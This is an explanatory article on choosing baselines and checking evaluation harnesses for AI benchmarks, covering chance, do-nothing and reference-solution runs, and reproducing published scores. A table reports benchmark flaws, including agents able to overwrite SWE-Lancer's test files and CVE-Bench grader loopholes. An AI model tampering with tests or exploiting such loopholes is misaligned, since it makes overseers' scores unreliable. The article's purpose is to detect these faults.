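# Baseline Comparisons in AI Evaluation: Checking the Implementation and Choosing Fair Comparators

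## What a baseline can tell an evaluator

In an AI evaluation, testers give an AI system a set of tasks and turn its responses into a score. Developers, governments and independent testers use these scores to compare systems and to judge whether a system is good enough, or too dangerous, for some use. A score alone is little help with either, so an evaluator needs a baseline, which is any other score, measured or calculated, to compare it with. Baselines can come from random guessing, a published result, another model or people.

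Suppose a model answers 52% of the questions on a test correctly. If each question has four options, random guessing scores about 25%, so the model does much better than chance. With two options per question, guessing would score about 50%, and the same 52% would be little evidence that the model knows anything. If the model's developer reported 80% on this test, the 28-point gap suggests that the evaluator and the developer used different setups, or that one of them made a mistake. If experts in the subject score 55%, the model looks almost as good as a specialist.

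These baselines can all be accurate at once, but the comparison with experts is of little use until someone explains the 80%. If the developer's figure is right, the model beats the experts by 25 points instead of trailing them by 3.

### How a run produces a score

A benchmark consists of items (the individual questions or tasks), reference answers and a scoring rule. A harness is the software that sends the items to a model, collects the outputs and scores them. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 57 harnesses, draws this distinction and explains why faults in a harness are hard to notice. An ordinary software test passes or fails, but an evaluation usually ends in an average over many items, so a fault can appear as a small shift in the score, with no error message. The shift can also be large. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues,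 2026) notes that LLaMA 65B, an open model from Meta, has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8, from different harnesses, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge.

An evaluation run starts with the items, goes through the prompt, model access, scaffold, output and scoring, and ends with an aggregate figure. An error can occur at any step without stopping the run.

The items themselves may be faulty. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, ran an auditing agent over 168 benchmarks and found critical issues, such as ambiguous tasks and wrong reference answers, in over 25.7% of the tasks. The auditor is also an AI system, though expert review and independent bug reports support its precision. Even when the items are sound, a rerun may use different ones from the original run. When Batzner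 and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a harness with a public archive of results, their run of one benchmark shared no items with the archived run. Both runs had used the same recipe, but the data-processing software had reordered the rows from which the recipe picked its examples.

Next, the harness puts each item into a prompt, and this step can fail. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights group, tested how language models recommend homes to buyers. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports that its automated scoring missed failures in the prompt template, which staff found only by auditing the raw data by hand. Even a prompt that works as written may suit a model badly, so evaluators adjust prompts, settings and tools to bring out what the model can do, a practice called elicitation.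 Too little elicitation understates the model's ability, but too much on the items used for the reported score overstates it by fitting the set-up to the test.

Model access is how the harness reaches the model, either through a company's online service or through a copy that the evaluator runs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guidance document from government institutes, warns that either route can deliver a degraded model. The provider may have stored the model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, or the template that separates the user's turns from the model's may be wrong. Batzner and colleagues found an example in HELM's archive, where the outputs of Pythia, a family of open models, were empty on one reasoning benchmark and the harness had scored every one as zero. When they reran the benchmark, Pythia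 produced text and scored low, but above zero. Anyone who saw only the archived average would have attributed the zeros to a weak model. Published results rarely include enough detail to rule out such problems. In the database that Batzner and colleagues assembled, 98% of result rows do not identify the platform that served the model.

An agent is a system that takes a series of actions toward a goal. Testing one involves both a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and lets it act in a loop. The scaffold's effect varies from model to model. On CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark on which agents reproduce published research results, switching from the CORE-Agent scaffold to Claude Code raised accuracy substantially for one version of Anthropic's Claude Opus and lowered it for another. A tool that returns nothing, or a step limit that ends the attempt too early, causes failures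 that look like a lack of ability. Faults in the agent's environment can also raise the score, for instance when someone has left solution files where the agent can find them.

The harness has to find the model's answer in its output. A model may simply write "B", but if it explains its choice at length and mentions all four letters, different extraction rules will pick out different answers. *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure* (2026) proposes an ambiguity rate, M, which bounds how far a score could depend on the choice of rule. An evaluator can compute M from stored outputs. If M is zero, the extraction rule makes no difference to the score in the configuration measured.

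Scoring may use a simple match against the reference answer or model-based grading, in which another language model marks the output, usually against a written rubric. The grading model can be too strict or too lenient, so the International Network asks evaluators to check a representative sample of its marks against human judgements. Scoring by fixed rules can also go wrong. Zhao and colleagues sorted 16,560 issue reports from users and developers of harnesses, and attributed 8.3% of them to code that ran but computed wrong results. The share was 25.9% among reports about scoring and aggregation. People report only the faults they notice, so these figures probably understate how common such errors are.

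Finally, the harness combines the item scores into one figure. Suppose the 52% came from 1,000 items, with 520 correct answers and 100 items on which the connection failed. Counting the failed items as wrong gives 52%. Dropping them gives 520 out of 900, or 57.8%, which would put the model above the experts. Batzner and colleagues document a similar effect for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. One set of predictions by Llama-2-7B yields 5.47 when the software averages the error over tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and 8.79 when it averages over words. In their papers, researchers often call both numbers "perplexity" without saying which they mean.

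### Checking the test and judging the system

An implementation check is a comparison made to find out whether the evaluation runs and scores as intended. A comparator is a baseline that supports a claim about the tested system, such as "better than the previous version" or "as good as a specialist".

These jobs require different qualities in a baseline. To check an implementation, the evaluator needs a score that is known in advance and conditions that can be copied exactly, even if the score itself is of no interest. An old open model with a well-documented score works very well, because the evaluator can run the same weights with the same settings. The same model may be worthless as a comparator, since a buyer or regulator learns almost nothing from seeing an obsolete model beaten. The developer's 80% in the opening example is also a useful check on the evaluator's own run, but comparing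 it with a rival's score would be a mistake if the developer had allowed its model several attempts per question and the rival had only one.

The experts' 55%, by contrast, is the figure most readers want. Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many evaluations lack a relevant human or other non-AI baseline, which readers need to interpret the results accurately. Their example is a diagnostic tool, whose accuracy one would want to compare with that of expert physicians. But the evaluator can't use the 55% to check whether the harness works, because nobody knows beforehand how far from the experts this model should land.

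An implementation check also cannot show which run is at fault. If two scores that should agree differ by more than chance would explain, the check shows only that something differs between the runs. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes moving existing benchmarks into a common harness, with the same agent, model, prompt and settings on both sides of each comparison. It reports routinely finding reference solutions that failed the benchmark's own tests, and leaderboard entries from software that differed from the public release. In the Pythia case, too, the error was in the published record.

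Matching a published baseline does not prove that an evaluation is correct. Two runs that use the same answer key will share its errors. Faults can also cancel out. On a test of 1,000 items, a harness might cut off 40 correct answers while a lenient grader passes 40 wrong ones, leaving the score unchanged. Nor does a match show whether the benchmark measures the ability in its title. In a related check, the FLARE paper's software recomputes every number in the manuscript from stored results. The paper claims only that the manuscript and results agree, not that the results are correct.

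Matching a published score is weaker evidence that a set-up is sound if faulty set-ups often match too. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 new set-ups contain a serious fault. Sound set-ups reproduce the published score 95% of the time, and faulty ones do so 40% of the time, because the published set-up has the same fault or the fault's effects happen to cancel out. Then 785 set-ups match, of which 665 are sound and 120 are faulty, so a match lowers the chance of a serious fault from 30% to about 15%. Of the 215 that don't match, 180 are faulty, so a mismatch raises the chance to about 84%. An evaluator can make a match more informative by choosing a baseline whose score would change under a likely fault, or by adding a second baseline that is sensitive to different faults.

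| Baseline | Main cost | Faults it can reveal | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor baseline: random guessing, one constant answer, or an agent that does nothing | Almost none | Credit for empty or wrong answers; a lopsided answer key; tasks that start out already solved | Anything that lowers a capable model's score |
| Reference solution run: known correct answers fed through the evaluation | Little computing, but someone must have the solutions | A grader that rejects correct work; a broken task environment | Faults in prompt, model access or elicitation; a lenient grader |
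| Prior result for the tested model | One run, plus the work of matching the published settings | Degraded model access; wrong prompts; truncated outputs; different items | Faults common to both runs |
| Reference model with a well-known score, run again | One further run | Faults in the harness that affect any model | Faults that affect only the new model, such as a wrong template |
| Earlier run of the same evaluation | Storage of logs and settings | Later changes in code, data or provider | Faults present from the start |
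| Human performance | Recruitment, pay and weeks of work; usually the dearest | Unclear, unanswerable or wrongly keyed items, if someone studies the responses | Harness faults, if people work outside the harness |
| Other AI systems or non-AI methods | One run each, with equal effort at elicitation | Implausible rankings, which hint at a fault affecting one system | Faults that affect all systems alike |

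### What official guidance asks for

Two government documents from 2026 deal with this work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a draft called NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, for comment from January 30 to March 31. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary, preliminary and meant mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, deploy or test AI systems. They cover how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run evaluations, and analyse and report results. One practice concerns debugging and common bugs. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University ask NIST to strengthen that part, because wrong answer keys can distort some measures more than they distort accuracy. If an agent confidently solves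 a task but is marked wrong because of a faulty key, it looks overconfident as well as incorrect. The International Network's guidance of July 2026 still links to the January draft.

The Network joins institutes from nine countries and the European Union, and it completed its document around a meeting in Seoul. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the Network meant the text to complement NIST's draft with more specific advice for third-party evaluators. To check the implementation, the document recommends that evaluators see whether early results are broadly consistent with scores from the developer or other published evaluations, and investigate substantial discrepancies. For comparators, it recommends considering human or AI baselines where they suit the purpose.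 When an evaluation compares AI with an alternative, it calls for validated baselines that are statistically robust in their own right, so that readers can tell whether a score of 10%, for instance, is strong or poor.

The advice on early results needs care. The document assigns this comparison to an "exploratory set" of perhaps two to five items. With five items and a developer's figure of 80%, a faulty set-up that really scores 52% would still get four or five right about one time in five, and a sound set-up would get three or fewer right about one time in four. Five items will therefore expose little beyond a model that returns blank answers. The document also tells evaluators to alternate small debugging runs with larger validation runs before the full test, and a larger run is a better place for the comparison. It gives no figure for a "substantial" discrepancy, and it does not treat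 matching scores as a reason to skip reading transcripts, the full records of what the model received and produced. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the Network's members had already agreed in February that quality assurance of this kind belongs in an evaluation even when resources are short.

The guidance covers only existing automated evaluations, mostly tests of capability. It leaves out building new evaluations, which have no published score to check against, and interpreting results, which is the main purpose of a comparator. It also excludes tests of safeguards, of how an AI system tends to behave, and of how much an AI system helps people carry out a task, so it offers little direct help with baselines for claims about safety. Evaluations of agents are excluded too, although according to the document many of its practices apply to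 them, and the Network has named agents as a priority for its next round of guidance.

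## Testing the scoring with systems whose score is known in advance

An evaluator can test much of a harness before running any real model on it. Short scripts take the model's place, each returning random letters, one fixed letter, nothing or the correct answers. The evaluator can work out beforehand what each script should score, so any other result points to a fault in the items, the answer extraction or the scoring. These runs take very little compute, and they also show readers the bottom and top of the scale for judging a real model.

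The script should return text in the form a model would use, such as "The answer is C", so that its output goes through the same extraction and scoring code as a model's. Calculating the chance score by hand gives the expected result but doesn't test that code.

### Random guessing

With m options per item, a random guesser is right with probability c = 1/m, which is 25% for four options. If the number of options varies, c is the average of 1/m over all items. A test with equal numbers of two-option and four-option items has a chance score of 37.5%.

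A single guesser will score somewhat above or below c, with a standard deviation of √(c(1 − c)/n) on n items. For the 198 four-option items in GPQA Diamond, a popular set of graduate-level science questions, the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75/198), or 3.1 points, so about 95% of guessers will score between 19% and 31%. A score of 28% is therefore no cause for concern, but a score of 40% almost certainly indicates a fault. The runs take almost no compute, so the evaluator can average 100 of them, which cuts the standard deviation to 0.3 points. That is enough to detect a scorer that accepts two letters instead of one on eight items, since this error would raise the average by one point.

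Chance-corrected accuracy puts tests with different numbers of options on one scale with the formula (s − c)/(1 − c), where s is the raw score and c is the score expected by chance. It is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect score. A raw score of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.20, with four options, 0.33 with ten, and −0.20 with two. If a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among all the options, the corrected score equals the share of items it knows. Real models can often rule out some options without knowing the answer, so it's safer to treat the corrected score as a change of scale than as the share of items known. The correction doesn't change the ranking of models on a single test, but it increases the random error, from 3.1 points to 4.1 in the four-option example.

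### The best of several guessers

Evaluators often try several prompts and report the best score. Luck alone will lift the best of ten random guessers above 25%. To account for this, *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) introduced the maximum-random baseline, which is the expected score of the best of t random guessers, where t is the number of prompts tried.

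Let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets k or fewer items right. All t guessers get k or fewer right with probability F(k)^t, so the best of them gets exactly k right with probability F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t. Multiplying each k by this probability, adding the products and dividing by the number of items gives the expected best score. On the 198 items it is close to 30% for ten guessers, so if the best of ten prompts scores 29%, it has done no better than luck. One guesser has about a 5% chance of getting 60 or more items right (30.3%), but the best of ten has a chance of about 42%, by the same formula.

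The adjustment matters most on small tests. With 100 two-option items, Yauney and Mimno calculate an expected best score of 57.5% for ten guessers. With 1,000 items, reaching the same figure would take more than 10,000 guessers.

Yauney and Mimno also measured how often replacing ordinary chance with the maximum-random baseline changes a conclusion. They deliberately chose hard tasks and six language models of about seven billion parameters, which they compressed to make the tasks harder still. They tried up to 200 prompts on each of 16 tasks. The best prompt beat ordinary chance in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255 (22%) it did not beat the maximum-random baseline. The share was between 3.3% and 9.8% when they reanalysed other researchers' published results, which involved stronger models, fewer prompts or larger tests.

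The formula assumes independent guessers. Different prompts to one model tend to produce some of the same answers, which makes a lucky best score less likely, so the baseline is probably a little too strict. The baseline also applies only to the items on which the evaluator chose the prompt. If the evaluator then runs the chosen prompt once on fresh items, the right baseline is ordinary chance. Readers often can't tell which case applies. In a random sample of 20 conference papers from 2023, Yauney and Mimno found three that described their results as the best of several prompts, and only one of these gave the number of times the items had been used.

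### Constant and empty answers

A script that answers "A" to every item should score exactly the share of items whose reference answer is A. If the evaluator runs one such script for each letter of a four-option test, the four scores should add up to 100%. A higher total means the scorer accepts more than one letter on some items, and a lower total means some reference answers match none of the options.

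The constant answer that scores best is the most common class, which the evaluator finds by counting the reference answers. Suppose that C is correct on 70 of the 198 items. Always answering C then scores 35.4%. Random guessing still averages 25% because, as Yauney and Mimno prove, a uniform random guess among m options is right with probability 1/m, however unevenly the correct answers are distributed. A model that favours C could reach 35% with no knowledge of science, so it has to beat the score from always choosing the most common class. Shuffling the options removes this imbalance on a multiple-choice test, but it can't help when the classes themselves differ in frequency, as healthy and diseased patients do.

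*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can spot writing errors in multiple-choice questions. One of its test sets has 4,123 human judgements about questions from student exams. Always answering "not flawed" was right 93% of the time on this set, and GPT-5 was right 87% of the time. By accuracy alone, a system that never finds an error therefore beats GPT-5.

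Balepur and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's kappa, a chance correction in which c is the agreement expected from how often the system and the human judges each use each label. The constant answer has a kappa of 0 and GPT-5 has 0.30. Gemma-3 27B, an open model from Google, matched the constant answer's 93% accuracy but had a kappa of 0.02. It found hardly any of the errors, which its accuracy alone would not show.

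An empty response should score zero. If the extraction code guesses when it finds no letter, empty responses will score about 25% on a four-option test, and a real model will get the same undeserved credit whenever its output is cut off before it answers. Model-based graders have also given high marks to systems that return the same output for every question. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model-based grader in WebArena, a benchmark of website use, marked empty replies correct on some tasks.

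### An agent that does nothing

Scorers for agent benchmarks often grade the final state of the agent's environment. A do-nothing agent, which stops immediately without changing anything, should complete no tasks.

Zhu and colleagues report that an agent that does nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks on tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customers' requests under the rules of an airline or a shop. An agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, passed 35% of the airline tasks. Some requests break the rules, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to look up the booking and refuse. The scorer compares the final database with the correct one and, on some tasks, searches the agent's reply for required text. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that never looked at the booking also passes.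 Another trivial agent, which replied with all the data it could find, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks.

The do-nothing agent looks even better on pass^k, the share of tasks an agent completes in all of k attempts. Most agents' scores fall as k grows, because they sometimes fail tasks they completed before. The do-nothing agent behaves identically every time, so its score stays at 38% for any k.

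Chance correction does not fix these scores. It gives the GPT-4o agent (0.35 − 0.38)/0.62, or about −0.05, as if the agent were worse than one that does nothing. The formula assumes that a system without the answer uses the floor strategy, which here is to do nothing. But a real agent may wrongly grant a refund and lose credit that the do-nothing agent receives. The GPT-4o agent's 35% could mean that it completed 56% of the tasks that the do-nothing agent fails and none of the others, or that all its successes were on tasks that the do-nothing agent passes. Separate scores for the two groups would show where it succeeded, and requiring the agent to tell the customer "no" would lower the floor.

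Zhu and colleagues assessed ten agent benchmarks for two properties. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can complete a task only if it has the ability being tested, and outcome validity if a passing grade means the agent succeeded. Seven fell short on task validity and seven on outcome validity. The table lists some of the faults, including two in CVE-Bench, a security benchmark that Zhu and colleagues helped correct. The last column is an inference from how each fault works.

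| Benchmark | Fault | Reported distortion | Cheap run that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench, airline tasks | An unchanged database counts as a correct refusal | 38 points too high | Do-nothing agent |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unchecked grading model | 1.4 to 5.2% too high | Empty replies, in part |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Live websites had changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent | Reference solutions, run again after release |
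| KernelBench | Tests varied the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high | None; it takes known wrong solutions |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents could overwrite the test files | 100% possible with no task solved | None; it takes an agent that tampers with the tests |
| CVE-Bench, one type of attack | The grader looked for a command in a log without checking that it had run | 32.5 points too high | None; it takes a failed attack |
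| CVE-Bench, another type | Agents could reach the target server by a shortcut | About 10 points too high | Trial runs in which every agent passes |

Running both a do-nothing agent and a reference solution would still have missed four of these seven faults. Under Zhu and colleagues' checklist, developers should supply a solver that completes every task automatically and report a trivial agent's score. OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, had neither.

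### A model that sees only part of the input

A partial-input baseline is a model that receives each item with an essential part removed, such as the question, so that only the answer options remain. If the remaining part contains no information about the correct answer, the model should do no better than always predicting the most common class.

The method comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Balepur and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Poliak and colleagues, who gave models only the second sentence of each pair. On several datasets, the models still did better than always guessing the most common label, because the wording of that sentence held clues to the label. Good scores on those datasets were therefore weak evidence that a model could relate two sentences.

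Multiple-choice tests have the same weakness. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on new items. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where chance is 10%. Corrected for chance, these scores are 0.19 and 0.34. The extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, which a language model wrote, lowered the chance score but also seem to have made the right answers easier to pick out. On MMMU-Pro, a ten-option test about images, the trained model scored 51% without seeing the image or the question.

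A repair to a test can look successful under one partial-input baseline and fail under another. GoldenSwag is a corrected selection from HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Models prompted with only the options score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but a model trained by Chandak and colleagues scored higher, at 93% against 87%.

These results measure how much the options reveal about the correct answer. It is harder to say how much a tested model uses these clues, since it may not need them when it can see the question. Before training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on the MMLU-Pro options alone. That figure is the better floor for an ordinary model's score, while the 41% is more useful to someone designing a test. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) offers some evidence that models do use the clues. It finds many of the same strategies in models' written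 reasoning on complete items and on the options alone.

A model that gets the right answer from the options alone has not necessarily taken a shortcut. Balepur and colleagues give the example of an item with the options styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or it might work out that the question is probably about recycling and answer that question. To separate these cases, they ask GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet to answer from the options and to guess the missing question. They count a shortcut only if the models find the right answer and a grading model decides that the guessed question differs from the real one. With GPT-5 as the grading model, its decisions matched human judgements 82% of the time, compared with 64% for always answering "no shortcut". The method is therefore better suited to estimating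 how common shortcuts are than to rejecting a particular item.

### Known correct answers

In a reference solution run, the evaluator feeds known correct answers through the harness and expects a score at or near 100%. On a multiple-choice test, the evaluator submits the right letter in several common phrasings. On an agent benchmark, the evaluator runs a stored solution in the same environment and under the same time limit that the agent will have. This gives the highest score the harness can award, which may be well above what people achieve. If only 95% of the reference solutions pass, and the other 5% of tasks are impossible, a model that scores 80% has completed 84% of the possible tasks.

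Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *FDE-Bench*, made both floor baselines and reference solutions a condition for including a task. Their benchmark, from September 2026, has 136 tasks in which an agent sets up an application so that it runs reliably as a service. In 66 tasks the agent starts from scratch, and in 70 it repairs a broken configuration. Three floor baselines attempt every task:

- a do-nothing agent that submits the files unchanged;
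- a script that copies the requirements mechanically out of the task's specification, without opening the application's code;
- a minimal program that merely answers on the right network port.

A task qualifies only if all three floor baselines fail and the reference solution succeeds. A crashed run counts as an error, never as a pass. The floor baselines completed none of the 136 tasks, and the reference solutions completed all of them. The best of seven language models completed 75.0%.

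FDE-Bench also awards partial credit, a quarter of a point for each of four stages. On this measure, the do-nothing agent averages 0.418 on the repair tasks, where parts of the service already work, and 0.004 on the tasks that start from scratch. Gemini-3.6-Flash, the top model, averages 0.932 on the repair tasks and 0.777 on the others. Part of this 0.16 gap comes from the credit that repair tasks give for parts that already work. Chance correction narrows the gap to 0.11, and it makes more sense here than on tau-bench because an agent keeps that credit unless it breaks those parts. The share of tasks fully completed needs no such correction, because the do-nothing agent completes none in either group.

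The floor baselines exposed a flaw in the task specifications during development. In a pilot, the script that copied the specification completed the tasks outright. An audit found that the early specifications contained 58 of the 61 values that the hidden checks looked for. Ding and colleagues discarded the pilot results and removed the leaked values before release.

Three other tasks needed repair between versions 1.0 and 1.1. One reference solution had stopped working because its packaged files had lost a setting, and the checks for the other two tasks crashed. Only the second version of the results includes these tasks. Two of the qualifying runs failed on a machine that was short of memory but passed on an idle one, so rerunning a failed reference solution is worthwhile before rewriting the task.

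### From symptom to fault

When a real model scores well below chance, the set-up is usually at fault, because guessing would give about 25%. On the 198 items, a score of 10% is almost five standard deviations below chance. The harness may be failing to parse some answers, or the answer key may be misaligned with the options, for instance because one file numbers them from 0 and another from 1. With a misaligned key, a model that really gets 80% right would score about 7%, since only its wrong answers can match the key and roughly a third of them will. Items written to attract a common misconception are an exception, because a model can score below chance on those even when the set-up is correct.

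| Symptom | Likely faults | First thing to look at |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing averages above chance | The scorer accepts several letters, or the count of options is wrong | Items that guessers get right unusually often |
| One constant answer scores far above the others | A lopsided answer key | A count of the reference answers |
| The constant answers add up to more or less than 100% | Items with several accepted answers, or with none | Items that no letter, or more than one letter, gets right |
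| Empty responses score above zero | Extraction code that guesses, or a lenient grading model | The stored grade for each empty response |
| The do-nothing agent completes tasks | Tasks that start out solved, or a correct outcome identical to the starting state | The success condition of each completed task |
| A partial-input baseline beats the most common class | Clues in the options, or a prompt that still contains the hidden part | The exact prompt that the model received |
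| Reference solutions fail | A grader that is too strict, a broken environment, an outdated solution or an overloaded machine | A second run on an idle machine, then the grader's log |
| A real model scores well below chance | Lost answers, or an answer key out of step with the options | Twenty outputs next to their extracted answers |

Several faults do not change the score of any of these scripted runs. With the shifted answer key, random guessing still scores 25%, and the reference solution still scores 100% if it takes its answers from the same key. A perfect reference run also doesn't show that the grader would accept a different correct answer. For example, one task in BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, asks for the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, one sensible query returns both and another returns only one. The grader compares results with those of a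 single stored query, so it would pass that query and fail the other. To guard against this, Ding and colleagues wrote a second, differently designed solution for each task, and their records show it passing on at least 132 of the 136 tasks.

Reference solutions also come from people who know how the grading works, so they can pass even when the task description is incomplete. One FDE-Bench task description didn't mention the stage where the grader fetches the submitted software from a registry. The reference solution still passed. Six models also got past that stage, but Claude-Sonnet-5 failed there, so the omission counted against only that model.

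The scripts also don't read prompts, so a harness can pass every scripted run and still send a real model a garbled question, format its turns with the wrong template, or connect to a degraded copy of the model.

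## Reproducing a published result before testing a new system

The evaluator has to run a real model to test the prompt, the template and the connection to the model. The most useful choice is a model with a published score on the same benchmark. The evaluator runs the new system only after reproducing that score.

The work goes in this order:

1. Find a published score whose settings are on record.
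2. Check that the same version of the model is still available, and that its score is well away from 0% and 100%.
3. Copy the original settings, including any that will change later.
4. Run a small pilot, then the full set of items.
5. Change the settings to suit the new purpose, one at a time, and record the reference model's score after each change.

### Choosing the result and the model

A good prior result comes with enough detail to rerun it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests models independently of their developers, publishes many such results on its benchmarking hub. It runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, with an empty system prompt and the default temperature of each model's online service. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. Epoch AI also publishes its task code and a log of each run, so another evaluator can compare prompts line by line.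 Defaults can change, so the evaluator should copy the actual value where the log gives one.

An evaluator can't keep the weights of a hosted reference model, so it's important to use a dated version name, such as gpt-4-0613. A published score for "GPT-4" could belong to any of several versions.

How visible a fault is also depends on the model's score. A fault that discards one correct answer in ten lowers a score of 60% by six points, but a score of 5% by only half a point. Near the top of the scale, the same fault would still be visible, but the effect of a lenient grader would not, because there are few wrong answers to mark as correct. A poor prompt may also have no visible effect if the items are easy for the model.

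The newest models now score close to the maximum on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent fixes a reported bug in an open-source Python project. On September 1, the top seven models on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a public leaderboard, scored between 95.0% and 97.0% with the same scaffold. An older model with a middling score is a better choice for reproducing a published result on this benchmark.

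### Settings that must match

| Setting | What to copy | How a mismatch moves the score |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset version and subset | Release number, split and list of excluded items | Up or down, depending on which items differ |
| Prompt and worked examples | Full text, including the system message and any solved examples | Usually down if the answer format is unclear; worked examples often help models with little training in following instructions |
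| Temperature | The number, not "default" | Higher values make runs vary more; the average can move either way |
| Reasoning effort | Named level or token budget | More effort tends to raise scores on hard items |
| Token limit | Limit per response and per task | Too low a limit cuts off answers and lowers the score |
| Tools | Every tool, with its version | Missing tools lower the score; web access can raise it by exposing answers |
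| Scaffold | Name, version and step limit | Up or down, by different amounts for different models |
| Scoring rule | Extraction code, tests, and any grading model with its prompt | Strict rules lower the score and lenient ones raise it |
| Number of attempts | Attempts per item and how they combine | Counting the best of several raises the score; averaging them does not |

A benchmark's name isn't enough information to reproduce a result, because even a simple benchmark can be run with many combinations of settings. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI compared how four code libraries run GPQA Diamond. The default temperature is 0 in EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, 0.5 in OpenAI's simple-evals and Groq's openbench, and 1.0 in the code that OpenAI released with its open model gpt-oss. Two of the four prompts include an instruction to think step by step. Openbench always uses a system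 message that describes the model as a helpful assistant, simple-evals chooses the system message according to the model, and the other two use none.

Epoch AI then ran gpt-oss at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. These differences were not statistically significant with only 198 items, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that the prompt or temperature matters for this model, though it couldn't rule out an effect of a few points. Epoch AI notes that prompts mattered more for older models and still matter a great deal on agent benchmarks.

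Scaffolds have much larger effects. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed the score by up to 11 points for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report similar gaps for older models. GPT-4o scored 23% with one scaffold and 33.2% with another. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% with Brand and Denain's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. Some models often failed to call the tools they were given. An evaluator who tried to reproduce DeepSeek's figure with another scaffold could therefore fall about 25 points short even if the harness had no bugs.

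Differences in which items are tested often have a smaller effect on the score. Evaluators of SWE-bench Verified commonly leave out tasks that won't run reliably on their machines. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, while Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a version with 484. Epoch AI estimates that leaving out the 16 tasks missing from its version would move GPT-5 Mini's score on the public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. In the worst case, a model that solved every other task but none of those 16 would gain 3.2 points from their omission.

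A new version of a benchmark can differ much more. Epoch AI puts the error rate of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at 43% in Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% in Tier 4, so a score on that version is a poor reference for a run on the corrected one. Sometimes the publisher of a score doesn't say which version it used. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) had to infer the version of LiveCodeBench, a coding test that changes over time, from the model's release date and footnotes when developers cited the test without a date.

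Scores also depend on the version of the evaluator's own set-up. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. Epoch AI gave the new set-up its own version number and retested key models, because the earlier scores were no longer comparable with new ones.

Token limits and reasoning effort affect each other, since a model that reasons for longer needs a higher limit. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens to run GPQA Diamond properly, so a lower limit would cut off some of its answers. The effort setting may also fail to reach the model. Epoch AI found that, for this reason, gpt-oss scored the same at all three effort levels with one provider. Running a few items at the lowest and highest levels and comparing output lengths would expose this fault.

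The scoring rule can push a model's score below chance. Epoch AI gives no credit on GPQA Diamond unless the answer appears in the required form, so Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs, below the 25% expected from guessing. Some benchmarks also use a second language model to grade the answers or, as in tau-bench, to play the customer. Epoch AI reports that the choice of this model can have a sizeable effect, so the evaluator needs to use the same one too.

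The effect of extra attempts depends on how a model's successes are spread over the items. Suppose a model scores 60% with one attempt per item. If it has a 60% chance on every item, at least one of three attempts will succeed on 93.6% of items (1 − 0.4³). If it always solves 60% of the items and never solves the others, the extra attempts add nothing. Converting a best-of-three score into a single-attempt score therefore requires the results for each item.

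For agent benchmarks, the record should also include the computing environment. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail spuriously depending on the operating system or Python version. The record should also include processor, memory and time limits, because a correct solution that runs out of time scores zero.

### From the pilot to the new settings

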